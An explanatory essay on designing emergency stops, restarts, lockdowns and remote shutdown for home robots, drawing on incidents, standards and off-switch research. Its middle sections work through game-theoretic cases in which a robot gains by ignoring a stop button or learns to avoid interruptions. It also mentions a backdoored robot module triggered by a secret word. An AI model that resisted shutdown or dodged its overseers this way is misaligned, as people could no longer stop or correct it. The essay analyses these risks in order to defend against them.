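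Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. The company said a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table, where it didn't have enough room (Min, 2026, *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*). An employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*).

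On either account, the robot's computer was probably working normally, so a watchdog would have received every heartbeat on time. Stopping the dance therefore depended on contact sensors or the staff. Three adults were touching the robot. According to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, NBC's technology analyst, Joanna Stern, said the machine must have had a kill switch but that the staff had been unable to use it.

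The people in the second incident should have known their machine much better. In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing reportedly lost its remote-control connection during a demonstration. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that it fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to restrain it. A column in Mint adds that the staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off.

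Evidence about both incidents comes mainly from videos and press reports, so the causes are uncertain. But in each case, several able-bodied adults nearby knew something was wrong and still couldn't stop the robot promptly. A parent alone with two children would probably do worse. Holding a robot down is also dangerous, because its joints can trap fingers.

Mint's columnist, Mala Bhargava, argues that a home robot needs a hardware switch that cuts power to its movement without relying on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's compliance. The switch should certainly be independent of all three. Cutting the power would have suited the robot in Beijing, which was already on the floor, but it would make a standing robot collapse or cause a robot lifting a person to drop them. The button should be simple, but it has to trigger a stop that suits what the robot is doing.

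### Starting again

Suppose a mother presses the emergency stop button because the robot's fingers have caught her son's sleeve, then twists the button back to see whether that frees him. If releasing the button restarts the robot, the arm may finish its movement and pull him along. Releasing the button should therefore only make a restart possible, and the robot should stay still until someone deliberately starts it with a second control.

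Rainbow Robotics' RBQ works this way. After an emergency stop, it carries out no movement commands until someone has released the button and initialised the robot again. The company sets out five steps:

1. Make sure that all people and animals are at least 2 metres away.
2. Turn the button clockwise to release it.
3. If the robot has fallen or shifted, put it back in its starting pose on a flat surface.
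4. Initialise it from the control software.
5. Check that the emergency indicator is off and that all the automatic start-up checks are green.

The 2 metres leave room for a second stop. If the robot sets off at 1.4 metres per second and the person has a thumb on a wireless button, it travels 35 centimetres while they react and another 70 while it brakes at 1.4 m/s². In a small kitchen, the person may have to start the robot from the doorway. A 30 kg humanoid that has fallen is harder to deal with, because many people can't lift it back onto its feet.

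The RBQ procedure has no step for finding out why the robot stopped. In a laboratory, someone would probably investigate anyway, but a household might start the robot again and repeat the accident. The safety controller should therefore record the cause and show it in plain words, such as "the left elbow moved after an order to stand still". If a person pressed the button, the robot can ask what they saw. The robot should also discard the command it was carrying out before the stop, look at the room again and move slowly at first. If it stops twice more for the same reason, it should go into lockdown.

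### Who may clear a lockdown

Anyone in the home should be able to stop the robot, including a child or a visitor, because a needless stop usually costs little. Restarting it is riskier, so fewer people should have that authority. The candidates can check different things:

| Person | What they can check | Main weakness | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The room and the people in it | Usually can't diagnose a fault, and may clear stops out of habit | Clear ordinary stops, and confirm that the room is safe after a lockdown |
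| Child | Very little | May treat the controls as a game | Stop only |
| Carer | The room and what the person needs | May be new to the robot | The same as the owner, during visits |
| Remote operator | Camera images and fault records | Can't see behind the robot or through a dirty lens | Clear ordinary stops if someone in the room agrees |
| Maker | Fault records and test results | Can't see the room, and may not answer at night | Confirm that the fault is fixed |

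The safest rule for clearing a lockdown is to require two checks, because no one in the table can make both alone. The maker or a repair technician is best placed to confirm that the fault is gone, but only a person in the room can confirm that nobody is under or against the robot. Under this rule, the owner can't clear a lockdown caused by a failed brake just by tapping "OK" on a phone, and the maker can't restart the arm while a toddler is sitting beside it.

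The Cruise crash shows the risk of relying on a remote view alone. Remote staff connected to the taxi within seconds, but the woman was underneath it. A remote operator looking through a robot's cameras may likewise miss a child behind its legs.

The main objection to requiring two people is delay. A man who lives alone and needs the robot to get out of bed can't wait until Monday for a technician. The maker should provide a person on call at all hours, and he should have a way to get help without the robot. No one should ever need permission to push the robot aside or lower a person from its arms, because the mechanical releases have to keep working during a lockdown.

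### Should a robot obey a child?

Suppose the robot is helping a frail man out of bed when his four-year-old granddaughter presses the stop button. If the robot goes limp when it stops, it will drop him. It seems natural to let the robot refuse, since it can detect that it is holding someone and the girl may not understand what the button does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a simplified version of this choice. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

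Let U be the action's value to the person, and let switching off be worth zero. A robot that acts at once gets the average of U, written E[U]. If it waits for a person who always decides correctly, good actions go ahead and bad ones are stopped, so it gets E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than E[U] or zero, so the robot has no reason to bypass the switch. If the action might be either good or bad, the robot does better on average by waiting.

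For example, a robot is about to clear some tablets off a table. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10. There is a 10 percent chance that they are someone's medicine, in which case clearing them is worth −40. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

If a reliable person can veto the action, the loss never happens and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Being open to correction raises the robot's expected value by 4, the expected loss that the person prevents.

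People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 40 × e = 9 − 13e

Waiting is worth more than 5 only if e is below 4/13, or about 0.31. A tired parent who is wrong one time in ten is worth waiting for. A toddler who presses at random is wrong half the time, so waiting is worth only 2.5, and the robot does better by ignoring the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". They add that the argument doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

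The result also depends heavily on how sure the robot is. If it puts the chance of rubbish at 99 percent, acting at once seems to be worth 9.5 and waiting 9.9 − 10.3e, where e is the chance that the person is wrong. The robot would then bypass anyone who was wrong more than about 4 percent of the time. If the true chance of rubbish is still 90 percent and the parent is wrong one time in ten, acting has an expected value of only 5, while waiting has one of 7.7. Overconfidence therefore makes a robot both worse at its job and harder to correct. But a robot that assumes total uncertainty can't judge which actions are worth proposing.

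### The case for disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that follows every order, but only by sometimes disobeying. For example, a car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

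But the proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might want. If the model leaves out something that matters, the robot obeys less than it should. In the extreme case, no preference in the model could make an order sensible, and the robot won't follow that order even the first time.

People often press an emergency stop after noticing something the robot has missed. If a robot tidying an apparently empty room hasn't detected an oxygen tube wrapped around its wheel, the order to stop will look like a mistake to it. A robot that weighed up the order would be most likely to refuse when the person knew better, which is a serious problem for an emergency stop. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

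Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examined what happens when the robot and the person each know something that the other doesn't. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which. Only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values if the code runs:

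| Computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing which code it has, the person's best policy is to allow the code only when they have the new version, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant can have a reason to bypass the off switch even when its goals exactly match those of a perfectly rational person.

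A robot holding the man by the bed also has private information, because it can sense his weight on its arms. Garber and colleagues found that if the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to them without losing anything. A robot should therefore announce what it is holding. But in some of their games, letting the AI and the person exchange a limited message made the AI defer less often, and so did giving the person more information.

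I think these results explain why a clever robot might resist being stopped, but they are a poor basis for designing a stop button. In each game, the person decides once, and asking them has no downside. The games also let the robot bypass the switch, which an engineer can prevent.

### Learning to avoid the button

A robot that can't disable its stop button may still learn to avoid people who press it. Suppose a robot learns from rewards and gets 10 points for carrying laundry through the living room, or 6 for folding it where it is. If a toddler stops it on half of its trips and an interrupted trip earns nothing, a trip earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay where it is. It might instead learn to pass through quickly, or to keep its button against the wall.

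In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that don't lead a robot to avoid or seek interruptions. They treat a press of the stop button as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, not as an event in the world for it to learn from. The override can freeze the robot or make it act, as in one example where it makes the robot step back from a cliff. The robot should then go on learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

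Some common methods already do this. In Q-learning, a robot that takes an action, receives a reward r and ends up in situation s′ moves its estimate of the action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is a discount for later rewards and the maximum is over everything the robot could do next. In the laundry example, this is the value of finishing the trip, so the estimate stays at about 10 however often the toddler interrupts. A related method called Sarsa uses the value of what the robot actually did next. Since half of the trips end in a stop, its estimate falls to about 5. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action that the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

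The guarantee is hard to apply to a home robot. It holds only in the long run, after the robot has tried every action in every situation many times, including harmful ones such as dropping a pot. While it is learning, the robot must also ignore some presses of the stop button at random, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it may ignore as many as one press in ten on its hundredth visit to a situation, which is too unreliable for an emergency stop.

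The guarantee doesn't cover every learning method either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which researchers often use to train robots to walk, among those that are not safely interruptible without changes.

Makers may create the same bias without using rewards. A company might train its policy on successful runs from thousands of homes and discard every run that someone stopped. A larger share of the remaining runs will then be ones in which nobody could reach the button in time. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias. A safer approach is to do most of the training in simulation and to check after each update whether the robot has begun to keep further from people or turn its button away from them.

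Orseau and Armstrong leave planned interruptions as an open problem. If a robot has to shut down at 2 a.m. every day for an update, it should first put down whatever it is carrying. But a robot that anticipates a shutdown is no longer learning as if nobody will interrupt it.

### Always obey, but choose the stop

The granddaughter's case is hard only if pressing the button makes the robot go limp. If the robot instead lowers her grandfather onto the bed and then stands still, it can obey her without hurting him. By the illustrative figures for the stopping rule, lowering a frail person is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above about half a percent, so lowering him is justified even if only one in a hundred of the girl's presses is a response to real danger.

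A home robot should obey every press of the stop button, and "stop" should mean the safest stop available. A robot with empty hands stands still, one carrying a pot holds it level, and one carrying a person lowers them. This answers the strongest argument for letting a robot refuse, which is that a mistaken press could cause harm, because most of that harm comes from the way the robot stops.

If the learned policy can choose how to stop, it could in effect refuse by deciding that the safest stop is to finish the washing-up, which would make the button useless. AI systems have interfered with their own shutdown in some experiments, so the stop must not depend on the AI's cooperation. The button should connect directly to the safety controller, which should have its own wiring to the motors and brakes. The learned policy should not be able to block or delay the signal, change the controller's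 settings or clear the stop afterwards.

The safety controller itself then has to choose how to stop, using simple measurements. Supporting half the weight of a 70 kg man puts about 340 newtons on the robot's arms, compared with 20 newtons for a 2 kg pot, so joint sensors can easily tell them apart. The controller might mistake a 25 kg load of shopping, which weighs about 245 newtons, for a person, but then the robot would just put the shopping down slowly. Recognising a clear surface is harder. The controller could use a location that the AI system stored earlier, as long as it holds the load still if its own sensors don't confirm that the surface is there.

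Each stop also needs a time limit. Without one, a robot carrying someone downstairs could treat the bottom of the stairs as its nearest safe stopping place and keep walking for half a minute. Lowering a person by 40 centimetres might take ten seconds, and the controller can check throughout that the arms are moving down as they should. If they aren't, it should lock the brakes and sound an alarm.

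The stop that the safety controller chooses can sometimes injure someone. If the girl's arm is between her grandfather and the mattress, lowering him will crush it. A second press of the stop button should therefore make the robot hold its position at once, whatever the controller has chosen. The robot should also announce what it is doing after the first press, so that nobody sees it lowering him and thinks it has ignored them.

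## What should happen when the connection fails or the robot is hacked?

Many home robots will depend on people and computers outside the home. The link to a remote operator can drop mid-task, or the maker's servers can go down and cut off every robot it has sold. In both cases, the robot's own software should still be able to bring it to a safe state. But if an intruder has taken over the robot, that software may be sending the dangerous commands.

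### When the remote operator disappears

NEO shows how a household might use remote help. The owner can end a booked session with a 1X employee at any time, and blue lights on the robot's ears show that somebody is watching, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X also lets owners steer NEO from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. Either way, the Wi-Fi may fail while NEO is holding a glass vase, which leaves it four main options:

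| Response | When it works | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | For a gap of a few seconds, if the robot is stable | On stairs, in a doorway or while holding someone up |
| Finish the current movement | When the vase is just above the table | If someone may have moved into the way |
| Put the object down and park | With a clear surface within reach | If the robot can't find a surface without the operator |
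| Hand over to onboard autonomy | For tasks the robot does reliably alone | For tasks that needed an operator in the first place |

The most convenient option is for the robot's own software to take over. In *Prompt2Auto* (2025), a laboratory arm detected that its operator's link had failed and continued the task itself. But owners book a remote operator for chores the robot can't do alone, so its software is likely to do them badly if the link drops. The software may also be slow. SMARTmania reports that a 1X model meant to take over such chores takes 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement, so 1X's NEO robot would have to hold anything it was carrying safely in the meantime.

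Remotely driven cars have the same problem. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car that calls an operator to guide it through roadworks it can't handle. If the link drops halfway, neither the operator nor the car can bring it to a safe stop. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system could stop the car safely without the operator. Similarly, an operator should not use a home robot to lift a full pan unless the robot could put it down unaided.

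The best response also depends on how long the link has been down. Suppose an operator is guiding a robot carrying a pan at half a metre per second. In a gap of 0.1 seconds, the pan moves 5 centimetres, which hardly matters. After 0.3 seconds, the robot should stop gently and hold the pan level. If the link is still down after ten seconds, it should put the pan on a surface it chose beforehand, and after a minute or two it should move out of the way and alert the household. A robot lifting a person over a bed should start lowering them within a second or two.

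A robot can hold still for only a limited time, because doing so uses power. In July 2026, Waymo robotaxis idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, as Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

A slow connection can be more dangerous than a lost one, because the operator keeps steering by old images. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) gives average delays of about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's remote helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At walking pace, a robot covers 21 centimetres in 150 milliseconds and 35 in 250. Waymo's helpers only advise the car, whereas NEO's operators control its movements directly. A robot could timestamp each image and refuse any command based on an image more than, say, 0.4 seconds old.

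Stopping too abruptly also has risks. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that braked when it lost its link, with a human driver close behind. They used about 186,000 starting scenes from recordings of a city street. If the driver behind took two seconds to react, 49 to 73 percent of scenes ended in a collision, depending on how the simulation modelled that driver. When the front car braked half as hard, the figure fell to between 19 and 35 percent. These are shares of simulated scenes, not crash rates. Gentler braking also makes the front car more likely to hit something ahead of it. A home robot is much slower, but a frail person holding its arm while walking could still lose their balance if it stopped suddenly.

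By the time the connection returns, the remote operator's hand has probably moved. If the robot's arm jumps to match it, a vase it is holding may hit the wall. The robot should therefore discard any queued commands, send fresh images and wait for the operator to deliberately take control again.

### Unplugging the router

Every safety function must run on the robot itself, including the stop button, the limits on speed and force, the detection of people, and the choice of how to stop. A remote computer may trigger an extra stop, but the robot must be able to stop safely without it. An onboard watchdog can monitor the connection by checking for regular signals, called heartbeats, much as it monitors the robot's own computer. A maker can test this by unplugging the router during every kind of task.

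Some robots would stop working if they lost their connection. Eilik, a pocket-sized companion robot, sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing, which generate its replies. "The brain isn't in the robot," the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal says in Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*. Although this dependence is tolerable in a toy, a machine that can lift an adult should not stop working when its connection fails.

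SMARTmania reports that NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task autonomously. The robot therefore needs a way to end such a task safely if the servers don't respond.

### A night in a hot bed

On 20 October 2025, a large part of Amazon's cloud service went down at about 3 a.m. New York time. Eight Sleep's smart beds depended on it. Some were stuck upright and others kept heating at full power, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. One woman had to unplug hers.

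During an AWS outage, the temperature buttons built into some beds stopped working because they needed the internet, according to aggregoctt's *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*. One owner kept tapping the buttons in the middle of the night and only found out in the morning why they didn't work. A robot's stop button could fail in the same way if its signal went through the maker's servers.

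Eight Sleep apologised and began sending out an offline "outage mode" the next day, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. Since the company could add this so quickly, the earlier dependence on the cloud was probably a design choice.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* describes the beds as stuck at their earlier settings. Continuing the last command is a bad default for a heater and a worse one for a robot arm. A bed's owner can simply unplug it, but unplugging a robot may make it fall.

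### Why many stops are worse than one

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that the helpers fell behind.

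Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation of city records. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the calls. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

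Waiting briefly for confirmation is usually sensible for a car, and Waymo says the practice had worked in smaller outages. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the traffic jam an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free them in a particular order. Testing a single car would not have revealed either problem.

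The same thing could happen with home robots. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in use and 50 staff on call, each of whom takes three minutes to check a robot and clear its stop. A single stopped robot would get help almost at once, but if all of them stopped together, the staff could clear only 1,000 an hour, and the last household would wait ten hours. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, wants rules that guarantee backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Doubling the staff in this example to 100 would still leave the last household waiting five hours.

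A better solution is to make robots need remote help less often. If a robot stopped only because it lost its connection, and its own checks find no fault, someone in the room should be able to restart it for tasks it can do without the connection. Waymo made a similar change by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

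Other sources of help may fail at the same time as the robot. A care agency can send somebody if one man's robot can't get him out of bed, but it can't reach all its clients if every robot in town stops. If a power cut caused the stop, lifts and phones may be out too. People who depend on a robot therefore need a backup that uses neither the maker's servers nor mains power, such as a hand-operated hoist and a neighbour who knows how to use it.

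Where the robots stop also matters. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan, some in moving traffic. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other cars had hit some of the robotaxis from behind. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang describes a passenger stuck on an elevated road who could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. An engineering professor suspected that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's servers and said they should have pulled over. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought the cars' "safe stop" function might not have allowed for so many stopping at once. A similar mistake in a care home would be for every robot to stop in a doorway.

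### How secure are today's robots?

Security researchers have recently taken control of several kinds of robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who gained full control of a Unitree G1 from nearby, without a password. He said the attack could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this on only two. Unitree has since released software that reportedly blocks the attack. Another researcher found that the credentials from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others, and the manufacturer fixed the problem in July 2026.

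A weakness in the maker's servers can affect a whole fleet of robots. Azdoufal remotely changed the memory and replies of a reporter's Eiliko, a sibling of the Eilik toy, and said an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 Eiliko robots at once, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The toy could only say disturbing things, but a humanoid with the same weakness could injure someone.

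A public database launched in December 2026 suggests that such flaws are common. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the database's 255 robot-specific records describe weaknesses that an attacker could use over a network without logging in, and that only 127 of the 255 have a confirmed fix. The group behind the database judged that 81 could have serious physical effects. The records describe known weaknesses, not attacks on households. Liu and colleagues found that researchers had paid relatively little attention to networks and the software that connects a robot's parts, so there may be many more weaknesses.

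### A door lock in a fire

An intruder and a fire can call for opposite responses. If a fire cuts the power, a fail-safe electric door lock opens so people can get out. A fail-secure lock stays locked so a burglar can't get in by cutting the power, but on its own it could trap people in a burning building. Many doors solve this by staying locked from the outside while a handle always opens them from the inside.

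A hacked robot should be physically fail-safe, which means it puts down its load, stops and lets people push it away. Its controls should also be fail-secure, so that it takes no new orders until someone with authority clears it. No security measure should disable the stop button or the mechanical releases, because people may need them to stop the robot or get free of it while its controls are locked.

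Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, could steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw could let an attacker cut off the real operator. Anyone in the room should be able to stop a home robot without a password, but a stop sent over a network should require one.

### What a security lockdown should do

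If a robot has strong evidence of tampering, such as altered software, it should take these steps:

1. **Stop moving safely.** The safety controller chooses the stop, as it does when someone presses the button, and ignores orders from the main computer and the network, since the intruder may control both.
2. **Cut the network.** The safety controller switches off the robot's radios directly, because a hacked computer could ignore an order to disconnect. This also cuts off remote helpers, so a person who lives alone needs a separate phone or alarm.
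3. **Keep the local stop working.** The button still matters because the intruder may have left behind a program that needs no connection.
4. **Preserve the logs.** The robot keeps them in memory that the main computer can add to but not erase. A technician copies them before restarting it, since a restart can destroy evidence, as it did in the Toyota case.
5. **Restore known software.** The robot loads a copy that the main computer can't alter. This copy may contain the flaw that let the intruder in, so the maker should fix that and replace any stolen passwords or keys before the robot reconnects.

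Restoring the software may not be enough if the weakness is in the AI. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ-роботів можна запрограмувати на небезпечні дії* reports that researchers at Binghamton University built an add-on module that made a robot behave normally until it heard a secret word, then follow harmful instructions. Removing the trigger usually ruined the module's ability to carry out ordinary household commands. If the maker's trusted copy includes such a module, restoring it brings the trigger back. The tests covered only openly available models, but they show why makers should check where each module came from.

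An intruder might also trigger the lockdown deliberately to cause harm. Liu and colleagues list the logic that halts a robot among the parts attackers can target directly. If one suspicious message triggered a lockdown, anyone able to send such messages could leave a disabled person without help. The robot should reject a single suspicious message and lock down only on stronger evidence.

### Should the maker be able to stop every robot?

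Suppose a faulty update makes each robot do something dangerous once every 1,000 working hours. If 10,000 robots work four hours a day, there will be 40 dangerous actions a day. An email warning might take a day to reach most owners, while a remote stop could reach almost every connected robot within minutes.

San Francisco's mayor asked for something similar during the power cut, and Waymo suspended its service. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A maker of home robots should be able to do the same.

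Whoever controls a remote stop can disable robots that people depend on. An attacker could use it to disable robots across a whole city, and a mistaken update could trigger it. A maker might also use it in a business dispute. 1X offers its NEO robot for $499 a month, and if a company stopped a robot over a missed payment, a customer who needs its help to get out of bed could be left unable to get up.

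Digital signatures protect against some of these abuses. The maker signs each order with a secret key, and the robot checks it with a public key that can verify signatures but not create them. Each order also needs a date and a number that never repeats, or an intruder could record a genuine stop order and send it again later. If every order needs signatures from two people, an intruder can't forge one with a single stolen key.

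However, a maker would also sign its own faulty update, so it should send updates to a few robots first. If 100 robots each work four hours a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours has a one in three chance of appearing on the first day. The maker would have to wait about a week for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

The maker can also stage a remote stop by stopping 100 robots, checking that none has fallen, and then stopping the rest over the next ten minutes. If the robots take 40 dangerous actions a day, spread evenly, fewer than one is likely during that delay. If an attacker is already moving the robots, the maker should stop them all at once.

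The most important safeguard is to limit what a stop order can do. The order should tell the robot to park safely, let the safety controller choose how, and not be able to cut the power. A robot carrying someone would then lower them first, even if the order came from an attacker.

The robot should also announce that the maker has stopped it, give the reason and explain how to get help. If the problem isn't urgent, the owner should get several days' notice. A remote stop could expire after a day or two unless the maker renews it, so that the robots don't stay locked forever if the maker goes bankrupt. But a dangerous robot could then become usable again, so the owner should have to read a warning and restart it deliberately.

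A remote stop can't reach a robot that is offline. It would be safer to let an offline robot continue with the tasks it can do without a connection, then limit it to light work at low speed after a week or so, than to shut it down after an hour without contact. With a one-hour limit, every long server outage would shut down all the robots at once.

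## What do standards and the law require, and how can a stop be shown to work?

No law or published standard yet sets detailed rules for how a walking home robot must stop. The European Union's machinery rules contain most of the right principles, but it is unclear whether they cover a robot that does housework. The most relevant international standard dates from 2014, and its replacement was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

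A standard is an agreed way of designing or testing something, and following it is usually voluntary. In the EU, authorities presume that a machine meets the law if its maker has followed a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed for that purpose. A maker that departs from the standard must show in some other way that its machine complies. According to ZDNet Korea's *“휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다”…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said that companies have little choice about following a standard once customers or regulators demand a certificate.

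### The standard for home robots

ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a safety standard for home robots. The first edition, published in 2014, is for personal care robots and covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry people. ISO confirmed it in 2020 and has since marked it for revision.

The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will cover robots for both personal and commercial use. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and it was still at that stage eleven months later. The listing for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives a publication date of 22 March 2026 but a status of "Not Published". Intertek, a testing company, refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar notice *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so publication may be close or already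 complete. Without firmer evidence, it is safest to treat the 2014 edition as current.

The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft revision includes many of the right subjects, such as stopping, braking, restarting, stability control, carrying loads and moving a robot in an emergency. Most hazards have their own section on verification, and a compulsory annex sets out how well safety functions must perform.

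Jae-Seong Lee, a critic of the revision, argues that it lacks limits and test methods. The draft's contents list partly supports this. The only annexes named after test methods are examples, one for braking distance and one for robots that board lifts, and neither is about falling. If the standard requires a robot to be stable but doesn't specify the floor, the load or the number of trials, two makers can pass after very different tests.

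An IEEE study group on humanoids had a similar concern about stability and called for agreed measures of balance and repeatable tests, because older standards are mostly written for machines that stay upright without power.

There are also reasons to keep a standard flexible. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, because the number of arms and legs varies and some robots have wheels. A test written for one body may not suit another. A force limit based on healthy adults could be too high for a baby, and a committee that set it too early might not correct it for years. But much of this argument is about limits, and test methods are easier to agree on. A committee could specify that a robot walks across a carpet carrying a 2 kg pot while someone freezes its main computer at random moments, and require the maker to publish how often the robot fell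 or spilled the pot. Buyers could then compare robots before anyone had agreed on a pass mark.

### The standard for robots that must balance

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could become unstable without power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Franklin gave a target of about May 2028. The text is still a committee draft.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, won't apply to homes. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers makers of household robots to other standards such as ISO 13482. The experts who know most about balancing robots are therefore writing rules for workplaces, where a fall is less likely to hit a child than at home. A maker of home robots could still follow the standard voluntarily and add tests for rugs, stairs and toddlers.

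Some of this division may disappear if ISO completes *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is meant to cover requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was only a working draft in April 2026.

### May an emergency stop leave the power on?

Two older standards cover emergency stops on machinery in general. IEC 60204-1 deals with a machine's electrical equipment, and ISO 13850 with the design of the emergency stop itself. Both normally require a category 0 or category 1 stop, either of which leaves the motors without power. A two-legged robot that followed this rule would fall over when it lost power, even if it had first come to a controlled stop.

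As an exception, IEC 60204-1 allows a category 2 stop where cutting the power would create additional risks, provided that the machine monitors the halt. If the halt fails, the machine must remove the power without creating a hazard.

The exception suits a robot that is holding a pot level or standing on two legs. The condition attached to the exception is hard to meet, because a robot may not detect that it is losing its balance until it has begun to fall. A maker that relies on the exception therefore also needs a way to get the robot down, such as having it sit on the floor as soon as it halts.

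### The EU's machinery rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding law. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

The regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines. The stop must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. Lowering a man onto his bed could count as such a movement, but a stop that made the robot drop him would clearly break the rule. The stop must also back up other safeguards rather than replace them, which makes sense for a robot whose hand moves faster than a parent can react.

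Several other requirements bear on a home robot:

| Requirement | Consequence for a home robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing the machine holds may fall if it loses power or its connection | The gripper has to stay shut without power |
| The machine must be stable enough not to fall over | A two-legged robot has difficulty complying, because it needs power to balance |
| Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine | A separate action has to start the robot |
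| Changes the machine makes as it learns must not lead to danger | The learned policy can't be allowed to raise its own speed or force limits |
| Certain self-learning machines must keep data on their safety software's decisions for a year | Investigators can find out why a robot stopped, or failed to |
| The machine must protect critical software from tampering and keep evidence of changes | The robot needs a log that an intruder can't erase |

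On a strict reading, a robot that collapses whenever it loses power breaks the first two rules. The regulation calls for anchoring a machine that isn't stable enough, but a walking robot can't be anchored to the floor. A maker could argue that a second battery and a separate balancing computer make a total loss of power extremely unlikely, but it is unclear whether an authority would accept that. A robot on a wide wheeled base could meet the rules much more easily.

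### Is a home robot machinery?

The Machinery Regulation covers machines for consumers, and under it makers should allow for consumers' inexperience. However, it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Its example is a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A maker could claim the same exclusion for a home robot that has Wi-Fi and does laundry.

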